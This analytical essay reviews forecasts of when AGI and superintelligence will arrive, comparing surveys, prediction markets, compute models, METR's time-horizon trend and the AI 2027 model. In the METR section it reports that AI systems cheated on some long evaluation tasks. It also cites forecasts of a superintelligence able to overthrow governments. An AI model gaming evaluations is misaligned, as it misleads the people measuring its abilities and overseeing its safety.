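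Besides the scenario, Griffin cites three other sources in support of the date. Amodei expected AI that surpasses people at almost everything in two to three years, a Google DeepMind paper described AGI as plausible by 2030, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thought it could arrive as soon as 2028. The last two are statements about what could happen, and a forecaster who gave 2027 a 10% chance could agree with both. Amodei heads Anthropic, which is trying to build such AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also note at the start of their scenario that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all predict AGI within five years. They had their own models and arguments, so the reasoning is not circular, but the agreement Griffin finds between the scenario and Amodei is weaker support than it would be if the two forecasts had been made independently.

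Several of Griffin's sentences also appear almost word for word in VentureBeat's *2027 AGI forecast maps a 24-month sprint to human-level AI*, which describes the scenario as newly published. A reader who saw both articles could easily mistake one assessment of the forecast for two.

Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who has long worked on AGI, is a source of the 2027 date independent of Kokotajlo. According to Al-Sibai's *Matter of Time*, an article on the site Futurism, Goertzel told a conference in Panama that people would most likely not build human-level or superhuman AI until 2029 or 2030, though there was a chance of it by 2027. He also said that AGI could then develop rapidly into superintelligence. The Digital Speaker's *Countdown to Superintelligence*, by a futurist who advises governments and gives keynote speeches, turns this into a "daring forecast" of superintelligence by 2027.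 It gives the earliest date Goertzel considered possible instead of the one he considered likely, and omits the step from AGI to superintelligence.

Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions and co-founded Singularity University, writes for a larger audience. *Tracking the Singularity*, an issue of his Metatrends newsletter, treats the spread of solar power as part of the approach of the singularity. He and his guests say solar power has doubled every 22 months for forty years. They concede that silicon panels are nearing their limits, but expect a newer material, perovskite, to continue the trend, "and then something else". Diamandis concludes that "the math works". Cheap electricity would help to run a superintelligence, but the forecast now depends on perovskite succeeding in the market and on a successor that nobody has named, and he mentions both as reasons for confidence.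 The same facts support a weaker conclusion, that the trend will continue if perovskite panels prove durable and cheap.

These writers may also leave out conditions because their advice does not depend on them. Marketing AI Institute tells business leaders to get ready whether AGI arrives in 2027, 2030 or later. Griffin writes that the forecasts in *AI 2027* may or may not be correct, and that their plausibility "should be enough". This reasoning is defensible for cheap precautions such as training staff, but not for expensive or irreversible ones. A firm deciding whether to close a department in 2027 needs to know if the chance that AI can do the department's work by then is 10% or 60%.

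### Money and attention

Company leaders have made some of the boldest predictions about when superintelligence will arrive. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collected several in late 2025.

| Who | Milestone | Date | Confidence, as quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | "we will have" |
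| Elon Musk (xAI) | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | None |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | AI more intelligent than all humans combined | 2030 | "100%" |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | AGI | Before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 | "probably" |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Superintelligence | None | "in sight" |

The first of Musk's deadlines has passed without such a system. Zuckerberg's claim can't fail because it has no deadline. Amodei made his claim at Davos in January 2025, but in an essay at the end of that month he was more careful and described 2026 or 2027 as only the most likely time.

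All four men lead companies that need investors and staff, and predicting that an enormously valuable product will arrive soon helps attract both. Meta was spending billions of dollars on a division devoted to superintelligence when Zuckerberg said it was in sight. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore treats such statements as weak evidence. The commenter adds that Amodei predicted something like AGI in two to three years, and twenty months later was still predicting it in two to three years. Amodei's estimate had moved later, but his first forecast had not yet failed, because two years had not passed.

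A leader's claim may be true even if the leader has an interest in it, but it is poor evidence by itself, because the leader would probably have said the same thing either way. Listeners have to judge it on other evidence. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this by specifying what Anthropic's prediction would have to mean and what progress would have to look like in the meantime, and it arrives at a probability of about 6%. It also gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes the prediction had been more precise. Altman also deserves credit for saying that OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was an "internal goal" and that "we may totally fail", a caveat that the Guardian preserved.

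Insiders may also know things that the public does not. Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months that AI was speeding up their research. Then, in November 2026, METR examined Anthropic's progress and estimated that the company was moving about twice as fast as in the past. Mowshowitz asks why anyone needed METR's estimate before believing the companies. Tadepalli doubts that AI explains most of the speed-up, but if METR's estimate is right, people who had dismissed the companies' reports as marketing were wrong about the speed-up itself.

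Sceptics have commercial interests too. Gizmodo's two doubters from the industry are Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who called the pursuit of superintelligence absurd, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who compared the excitement about AGI to hypnosis. Both companies sell software to offices, and customers who expect AGI soon might hesitate to sign long contracts. Journalists can also simplify forecasts in ways that favour the sceptics. The experts in Gizmodo's headline belong to a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and they gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress in which AI outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The headline mentions only their disagreement and omits that probability, much as other headlines presented a most likely year as a firm prediction.

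The evidence that the speaking business favours early dates is mostly circumstantial. Griffin's page ends with a button for booking a keynote, and a talk about 2027 is presumably easier to sell than one about an uncertain decade. But speakers can also sell reassurance, and advice to prepare for any date sells equally well whichever date is right. The evidence that speakers lack a reason to be accurate is stronger. Griffin's biography lists clients, awards and a compliment from NASA, but not earlier forecasts and their results. In Newsletterly's directory entry *Peter H. Diamandis*, Diamandis promises to show readers trends "10+ years before everyone else" and mentions the chief executives who subscribe. Famous clients are evidence of a good reputation, but a client who wants to judge a speaker's accuracy has to find the old predictions and check them.

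AI Futures Project has graded its own forecasts. In July 2026, with more data, it revised its estimate of actual progress from about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027* to about 75%. The group chose the measures itself, which is a weakness, but it published enough for others to redo the calculation. A consultancy could do the same with a page of dated predictions. Until it does, an audience can't tell whether an interesting futurist is usually right.

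### Forecasters listening to one another

People who forecast AI often work together, read the same blogs and go to the same parties. If they adjust their dates to fit in, the whole community's forecasts can shift without any new evidence. AI Futures Project published Lifland's history of his own medians, which gives a possible example. In 2021 his median for AI that transforms the world was 2060, and he deliberately discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those who expected AI soon. His median for AGI was 2038 in January 2024 and moved to 2035 in the middle of that year. He has forgotten exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines.

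Those three years are a small part of the total change in his forecast. He says he moved to 2050 in July 2022 because he had badly underestimated AI's scores on two benchmarks. He attributes his later move to 2032 to an early version of the group's model and to better test results than he had expected. By his account, then, most of the change came from evidence. His account is an imperfect source, though, because forecasters can misremember their reasons and few people notice when they are conforming.

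Social pressure can also make forecasts more cautious. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that it had led earlier forecasters, including Joe Carlsmith, to choose respectable numbers. Carlsmith's report put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at only 5%. The reader's evidence is that Carlsmith and another forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, later revised their estimates in the direction general opinion had moved. Cotra attributed her revision mainly to further thinking and discussion. General opinion may have moved because AI improved, in which case both would have revised their estimates even without social pressure.

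It is often sensible to defer to peers. Someone with no time to study chip supply should give weight to people who have studied it. But outsiders can then mistake deferential forecasts for independent ones. Suppose one forecaster studies the evidence and arrives at 2030. Two colleagues who would have said 2045 on their own respect her judgement and move to 2035. All three have behaved reasonably, but a journalist who reports that three experts expect AGI by 2035 is relying on one investigation and two colleagues' trust in it. Forecasters could prevent this by publishing two dates, one from their own analysis and one that takes other people's views into account. AI Futures Project does something close to this when it lists its model's output separately from its authors' overall judgement.

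### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast of a technology, unlike a forecast of the weather, can help bring about what it predicts by attracting money and talent. The sociology of expectations, a branch of research on science and innovation, studies how this happens. Suppose investors come to believe that superintelligence is five years away. They pay for larger data centres, ambitious students choose AI over other fields, and rival companies hurry to keep up. Progress then speeds up, which makes the forecast look right. People seeking investment therefore have a reason to leave out the forecast's conditions, since an investor who reads "if someone invests a great deal of money" may wait for someone else to do it.

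Critics have suspected *AI 2027* of being a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter answers by quoting the scenario's footnote, which "emphatically" denies any attempt to create one and expresses hope that the events depicted will not happen. But a prophecy can fulfil itself against its author's wishes. Alexander also hoped that the scenario would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", and that belief could encourage an investor as easily as it could alarm a voter. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

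It is unknown how much the scenario affected investment, if at all. Companies were already building on a huge scale when it appeared, and their leaders' promises seem more likely to have influenced investors than a story in which AI may kill them. A forecast can also make itself wrong if it frightens enough people that governments impose the slowdown AI Futures Project wants, and superintelligence then doesn't arrive by the predicted date. More investment can make a forecast come true only if progress was held back by a lack of money rather than the lack of a new idea.

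### Do people update in only one direction?

Tadepalli accuses people in the field of "suspiciously asymmetric" updating, moving quickly towards short timelines and slowly away from them. After METR's report on Anthropic, people posted that the results made them feel physically ill. He sees no comparable reaction to evidence against short timelines. He counts Google DeepMind's progress as such evidence, because it caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks after many people, himself included, had counted it out. If AI were already the main thing speeding up research, he argues, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead.

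Mowshowitz had offered a different explanation four days earlier. He argued that many of the people who suddenly shortened their timelines in November were catching up, because the companies' statements and the trend in capabilities had already justified shorter timelines. A late correction looks like an overreaction because people respond to several months of evidence in one week. He also worried that some people really were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a possibility.

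Over the past two years, forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Wiblin (2026) recalls that short timelines spread through the AI world early in 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and that in the second half of the year forecasts moved to later dates than before the models appeared. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), who say they had told readers to expect updates in both directions, moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

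This answers the charge that forecasters never lengthen their timelines, but Tadepalli's complaint is mainly about speed. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, and less than three months later he and his co-authors all thought it likely in 2027. Timelines had lengthened more gradually in 2025. Unequal speed can be reasonable, since one startling report should move people further than a series of mildly disappointing results. But revisions should not be predictable. A forecaster who can tell which way her next revision will go should make it now, and one who revises in the same direction month after month has probably been ignoring something.

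By that standard, Mowshowitz's explanation is also a criticism. If people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, they had been resisting evidence for fast progress, which is the opposite of the bias Tadepalli describes. The same people could have done both, by resisting the evidence for too long and then shortening their timelines too much. Tadepalli himself largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, then thought about them further and publicly withdrew much of his support less than three weeks later.

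## How are timeline estimates made?

Whether a forecaster is right to change a date depends on how she arrived at it. She may have surveyed AI researchers or pooled the guesses of people with good forecasting records. She may have estimated how much computing power a human-level machine would need, worked out how often comparable research projects succeed, or extended a trend in test results. All these methods depend on assumptions, only some of which forecasters state.

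### Surveys of AI researchers

In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, which they published in a journal in 2025. The 2,778 respondents had recently published in leading AI venues. Some were asked how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was by certain years, and others were asked in which years it would reach certain probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% points in their 2016 and 2022 surveys were 2061 and 2060, so almost the whole change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

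A separate group of respondents estimated when labour would be fully automated, and their combined probability did not reach 50% until 2116. Full automation means that for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that occupations are just bundles of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

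Most of the 69-year gap is probably a framing effect, meaning that the way the question was asked changed people's answers. Grace and colleagues first asked the labour group when particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated. Someone who has just pictured a machine performing surgery may well give a later date than someone who has thought about "every task" in the abstract.

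Sarma and colleagues make the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and for the automation of every job look easier to explain than it is. Language models drafted most of their text, and one chapter describes HLMI as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Grace's respondents gave dates for a much harder milestone, and they still expected it decades before every job would be automated.

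The answers also conflict about AI research. According to 80,000 Hours, the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 25% chance by about 2032, but the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. These can't both be right, since doing every task includes doing AI research. The figures come from different sets of questions, so perhaps no single respondent gave contradictory answers. Still, quoting 2047 as the expert view leaves out other answers in the same survey that imply a much later date.

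Researchers have also underestimated how soon some advances would come. In 2022, they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023, they changed the date to 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. They are experts in building AI, which doesn't require skill at forecasting it.

In the HLMI question, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume only that science continues without major disruption. A researcher who answered 2047 may have expected present methods to suffice with more chips, or may have allowed twenty years for a new idea. The published median combines both kinds of answer.

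### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to see when they change their minds. Its panel, LEAP, includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their answers in writing. The most recent survey to cover AGI ran in April and May 2026. The next survey, which the institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered the risks of AI rather than timelines.

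For the spring survey, the institute defined AGI as a system on sale to the public that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile. It must do so on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The definition therefore excludes a system that a company keeps to itself or that is too expensive to run.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute first asked how likely that was, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked in which year AGI would arrive if it did. Combining the two answers gives a rough unconditional forecast for the experts.

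| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional chance passes 50% in about 2057, seven years after the date in the institute's own heading. (The product is only approximate, because the two medians may belong to different people.)

Strictly, the panelists were forecasting the panel's own opinion. The institute asked for the chance that more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, because no outside body is likely to certify it. Asking about the panel's opinion is reasonable here, but it caused a misreading in 2025. An earlier survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each description as the best match. An answer of 23% for "rapid" does not mean a 23% chance of rapid progress, because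 a panelist may be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". According to the comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers objected. The 23% that Gizmodo's headline left out came from this question, and is better understood as an expected share of votes.

In spring 2026 the panelists also forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate. The best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the increase expected over eight months had occurred in under three weeks.

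The panel's 2025 forecasts on mathematics look cautious too. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, about a year later. An early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but a quarter of the experts had put the chance at 30% or less.

Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours review, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. By his estimate, when a leader promised something within six months, people should have expected it to take six to eighteen. These results, like the 2022 tournament's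 wrong forecast about the Olympiad, are only weak evidence that a long-range date such as the panel's 2050 is too late.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who cares to enter one, and scores them when the answer is known. Its main AGI question dates from August 2020, when Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked for the date on which someone would devise, test and publicly announce such a system. A copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* on the prediction market Manifold gives the full criteria. A single, unified system must be able to

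- convince judges that it is human in a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio, when the judges are trying to expose it;
- assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions;
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer to each.

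80,000 Hours considers this definition both too strict and too lax. An AI that could do any remote job would fail if it could not control a robot well enough to build the car. But a system could pass all four tests without being able to work independently for weeks or have an original scientific idea.

The median forecast has moved a long way, and not always in the same direction.

| When people forecast | Median date for general AI |
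|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 |
| Early 2025 | About 2031 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 |

In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that general AI would arrive between March 2028 and October 2036, with a 25% chance that it would come earlier and 25% that it would come later or not at all. Their median date for "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone, was September 2027. That was within three weeks of their October 2025 median, although their date for general AI had shifted earlier by almost three years over the same period.

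In a third question, people estimated how long after weakly general AI someone would create superintelligence, and the median answer was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. The two dates could be consistent, since general AI needs the robot and superintelligence does not. Their order may also be an accident of the calculation. Only 357 people answered the third question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, and adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total.

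Metaculus forecasters have a good record on short-range questions, but that record comes from practice they can't get with AGI. Participants also decide for themselves whether to take part. In 2022, 33 superforecasters used the same definition and gave general AI a 25% chance by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record and more interest in AI, gave it about 28% by 2030. Some of that difference comes from events in the intervening year, including the release of ChatGPT, but much of it probably comes from who was answering.

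The question has no preconditions, so the combined figure is unconditional, but readers can't tell how much anyone allowed for a war over chips or a government ban.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that became the standard reference for dates based on computing power. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To do this, she estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI and when someone would be able to afford that much.

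For the first part, Cotra used quantities from biology, which she called "anchors". The lowest is the number of calculations a human brain performs in learning what an adult knows. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, it performs roughly 10²⁴ by the age of thirty, or about 10⁹ seconds. The highest anchor, about 10⁴¹, is an estimate of all the calculations our ancestors' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to anchors in between, which she based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

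For the second part, Cotra projected three trends: falling chip prices, algorithms that need less computation for the same result, and developers' growing budgets. She then calculated, for each anchor, the date at which the cost would fall within the largest budget. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, and her median was around 2050.

The anchors are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, so the date depends heavily on how much weight the forecaster gives each one, which is a matter of judgement. The lowest anchor has since proved too low, because OpenAI used about twenty times that much computation, by outside estimates, to train GPT-4, which was not transformative in Cotra's sense. Like earlier forecasts based on the brain's processing power, the method assumes that once someone can afford the computation, the right training method and data will be available or will follow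 soon. Sarma and colleagues report that analysts who later updated the figures for spending and algorithms got a date of about 2030.

Forecasters have since based their estimates on the measured performance of real AI systems instead of the brain. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in 2023, in which AI that does part of the research speeds up the rest. The AI Futures Project's model uses "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, and originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much of it is needed to automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa, summarised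 in METR's *Notes*, has only eight adjustable quantities and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

### Base rates

Davidson took a very different approach in a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors". He asked what someone should believe if she knew that people had been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success, but nothing about how AI works or how well it was doing. By AGI he meant a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

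He treated each year as a trial that could have succeeded. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *m*, and *n* years have gone by without success, then

chance of success next year = 1 / (*m* + *n*).

Each failure lowers the chance slightly, because repeated failure is evidence that the problem is hard. The eighteenth-century mathematician Laplace proposed a rule of this kind with *m* = 2. For AGI, that would mean a 50% chance of success in the first year, which Davidson thought absurd. He looked at how often ambitious research goals succeed and settled on an *m* of about 300.

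By the end of 2026, seventy years had passed without AGI, so the chance for 2027 is 1 in 370, or 0.27%. The chance of getting through all ten years from 2027 to 2036 without AGI is 369/379, so the chance of AGI in that period is about 2.6%. Davidson's central estimate for 2036, made in 2021, was higher, about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He reached it by also counting trials in units of research effort or computing power, not only in years. Both have grown so fast that one recent year counts as many early ones.

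The result depends on *m* and on what counts as a trial, and Davidson had little data to support either choice. It also assumes that AGI is possible and that people will continue to work on it. The low figure is a starting point, not a finding that AGI is unlikely in 2026, because the method deliberately leaves out everything that AI systems have done. Someone who begins at 3% and ends at 60% needs strong evidence to justify the change, and the base rate shows how strong that evidence must be.

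### METR's time horizons

Most of that evidence now comes from trends in what AI systems can do, and forecasters rely on METR's trend more than any other. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the AI takes.

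Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR obtains the number. Its researchers have over a hundred tasks, nearly all in software, and time skilled people doing them. They run each AI about eight times on every task. Then they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In a simple form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ),

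where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply performance falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented system with a horizon of 12 hours and *b* = 1. It succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks, on 80% of 3-hour tasks, and on 20% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 3 hours, and anyone who quotes a horizon without the success rate may be out by a factor of four.

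METR plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months, with signs of a recent acceleration. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks and measured 14 of the original 33 models again. The results for each model were mostly similar, but the recent trend was faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's fit for models released after 2023 gave a doubling time of 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158 days.

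The doubling time makes a large difference to when an AI might complete a task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours. METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours would take a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings, which is about 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months and about 27 if it doubles every seven. The second row of the table starts from the later Mythos preview, for which the panel's organisers quote METR's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Reaching 167 hours from there would take 5.75 doublings.

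| Starting point | Success rate | One-month task if doubling takes 4 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 50% | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Mythos preview, May 2026 | 80% | April 2028 | September 2029 |

The four dates all come from METR's measurements, yet they span more than two years. Requiring 80% success delays the date by about as much as assuming the slower trend does. A one-month horizon would not be AGI, because the tasks are software problems that a computer can mostly score, and people disagree about how far success on them carries over to ordinary work.

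The extrapolation assumes, without saying so, that whatever has driven the trend will continue. A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *METR Time Horizons*, gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 because companies expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Companies could expand it quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but once it uses a large share, they can expand it only as fast as they buy chips. The post therefore gave a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027 as a best guess. That slowdown had not appeared by June 2026, when METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 was probably a roughly on-trend advance.

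However, METR could not put a number on Mythos 5's ability, because the model failed too few of METR's 38 hardest software tasks to establish an upper limit. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and METR's staff thought it probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure. The longest estimates are also the least reliable. Metavert notes that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the AI had cheated, and that METR lowered its figure for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12 after correcting a mistake. The trend that forecasters mainly use is therefore least certain for the most capable models, which matter most to their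 forecasts.

### How independent are the methods?

Surveys, prediction platforms and compute models calculate their dates differently, but the people making the forecasts read the same news. Sarma and colleagues observe that all three have moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this strengthens the signal because the methods are independent. However, several of the forecasts draw on the same work by METR. The AI Futures Project uses METR's measurements in its model, and Kokotajlo and colleagues gave METR's revised data as a reason for their earlier dates in April 2026. LEAP panelists forecast METR's horizon directly. Metaculus forecasters can read all of this work before entering their own forecasts.

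A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose four methods are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Averaging them is then as good as averaging

4 / (1 + 3*r*)

independent methods. If *r* is zero, the four count as four. If *r* is 0.8, they count as about 1.2, so the last three add almost nothing to the first. Nobody has measured *r* for AI forecasts, but it is unlikely to be close to zero when one model release can move them all.

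The events of November 2026 are an extreme case. METR guessed in a report on Anthropic that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the company's speed-up, and Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier because of that report. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then predicted very rapid progress in an interview. The day after it came out, Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that the interview had given him another reason to shorten his own timelines.

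Forecasters reasonably responded to the same report, but any error or gap in it then affects all their forecasts. Tadepalli points out that METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, but not whether a superhuman AI researcher would go on to outperform experts in every other field. People who doubt that step say that progress in those fields depends on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data from other kinds of work. The report gives them no reason to change their minds, however many forecasters cite it.

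Davidson's base rate is both the most independent and the least informative of the methods, because no model release short of AGI can affect it.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In late 2026, forecasters still gave dates that differed by decades. Several of the most quoted dates come from Patel's podcast. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel defends his own forecast. He also brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress.

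Nathan Benaich, an investor, made the shortest forecast, "AGI 2027", as the last of nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that Benaich graded his previous ten predictions, rating two right, five partly right and three wrong. But he doesn't define AGI in this one, so it is unclear how he will grade it.

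| Forecaster | Milestone | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 | Within a year of November 2026 |
| Nathan Benaich | AGI, undefined | None given | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" | During 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% | Before 2028 |
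| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% | During 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% | Before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% | Before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 50% | 2040 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | "Expect" | By 2030 |
| Metaculus forecasters, mid-2026 | General AI, including robotics | 50% | November 2030 |
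| Thomas Kwa, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | Model's central result | About 2032 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI on sale at a limited price, if it arrives before 2100 | 50% | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 50% | 2050 |

The bottom four rows predate METR's November report, and some of those forecasters would probably give earlier dates now. Few of the rows are directly comparable, because their milestones and conditions differ. The exceptions are Kokotajlo's and Erdil's, which give probabilities for the same event by the same date. According to Patel, the two agreed that the difference between them was not huge.

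Their disagreement would also be hard to settle. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is exactly 50%, and someone starts out trusting him and Erdil equally. If such an AI arrives before 2029, she should be 71% confident that Kokotajlo's forecast was better (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2)). If it doesn't, she should be 62% confident that Erdil's was (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5)). Either way, she would still have a good deal of doubt about whose method to trust next time.

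## How sound is the model behind AI 2027?

Readers can inspect Kokotajlo's method more closely than most because he and his colleagues at AI Futures Project publish the model behind their dates. Anyone can trace how much of each date came from measurements of AI and how much from the forecasters' own choices. The group released the first version of the model with *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has revised it several times since. A physicist who writes as titotal examined the first version in detail and found mistakes, and the group later listed others it had found itself.

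### The April 2025 model

The model forecast when the first superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as an AI company would be with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and 30 times as fast. In the scenario, full automation of coding starts the rapid progress of 2027 that ends in superintelligence.

The simpler of the model's two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizons. In early 2025 the best public system had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Lifland judged that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, and another forecaster on the project chose six weeks. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months. They gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about 40% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

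The program also included a speed-up from AI. It moved forward one day at a time, and the further AI had advanced, the more progress each day brought. This applied to every curve, so even the "exponential" one grew faster than exponentially. The program repeated the calculation many times with different values for the unknown quantities, which produced a spread of dates.

The forecasters preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It started from the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems from METR. It then added time for AI's time horizon to reach tasks of about 100 hours, and for AI to overcome obstacles that benchmarks leave out, such as working with very large programs. The forecasters' central estimates were about 18 months for the horizon step and another 24.5 months for the obstacles, before any speed-up from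 AI. With Lifland's settings, the speed-up brought the median date forward by about four years.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), titotal objects most strongly to the curve with shrinking doublings. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *a*, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ) / *a* months.

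As *n* grows, (1 − *a*)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches *T*/*a*. With the model's values, that is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after the start, however short it was at first, and passes every finite threshold before then.

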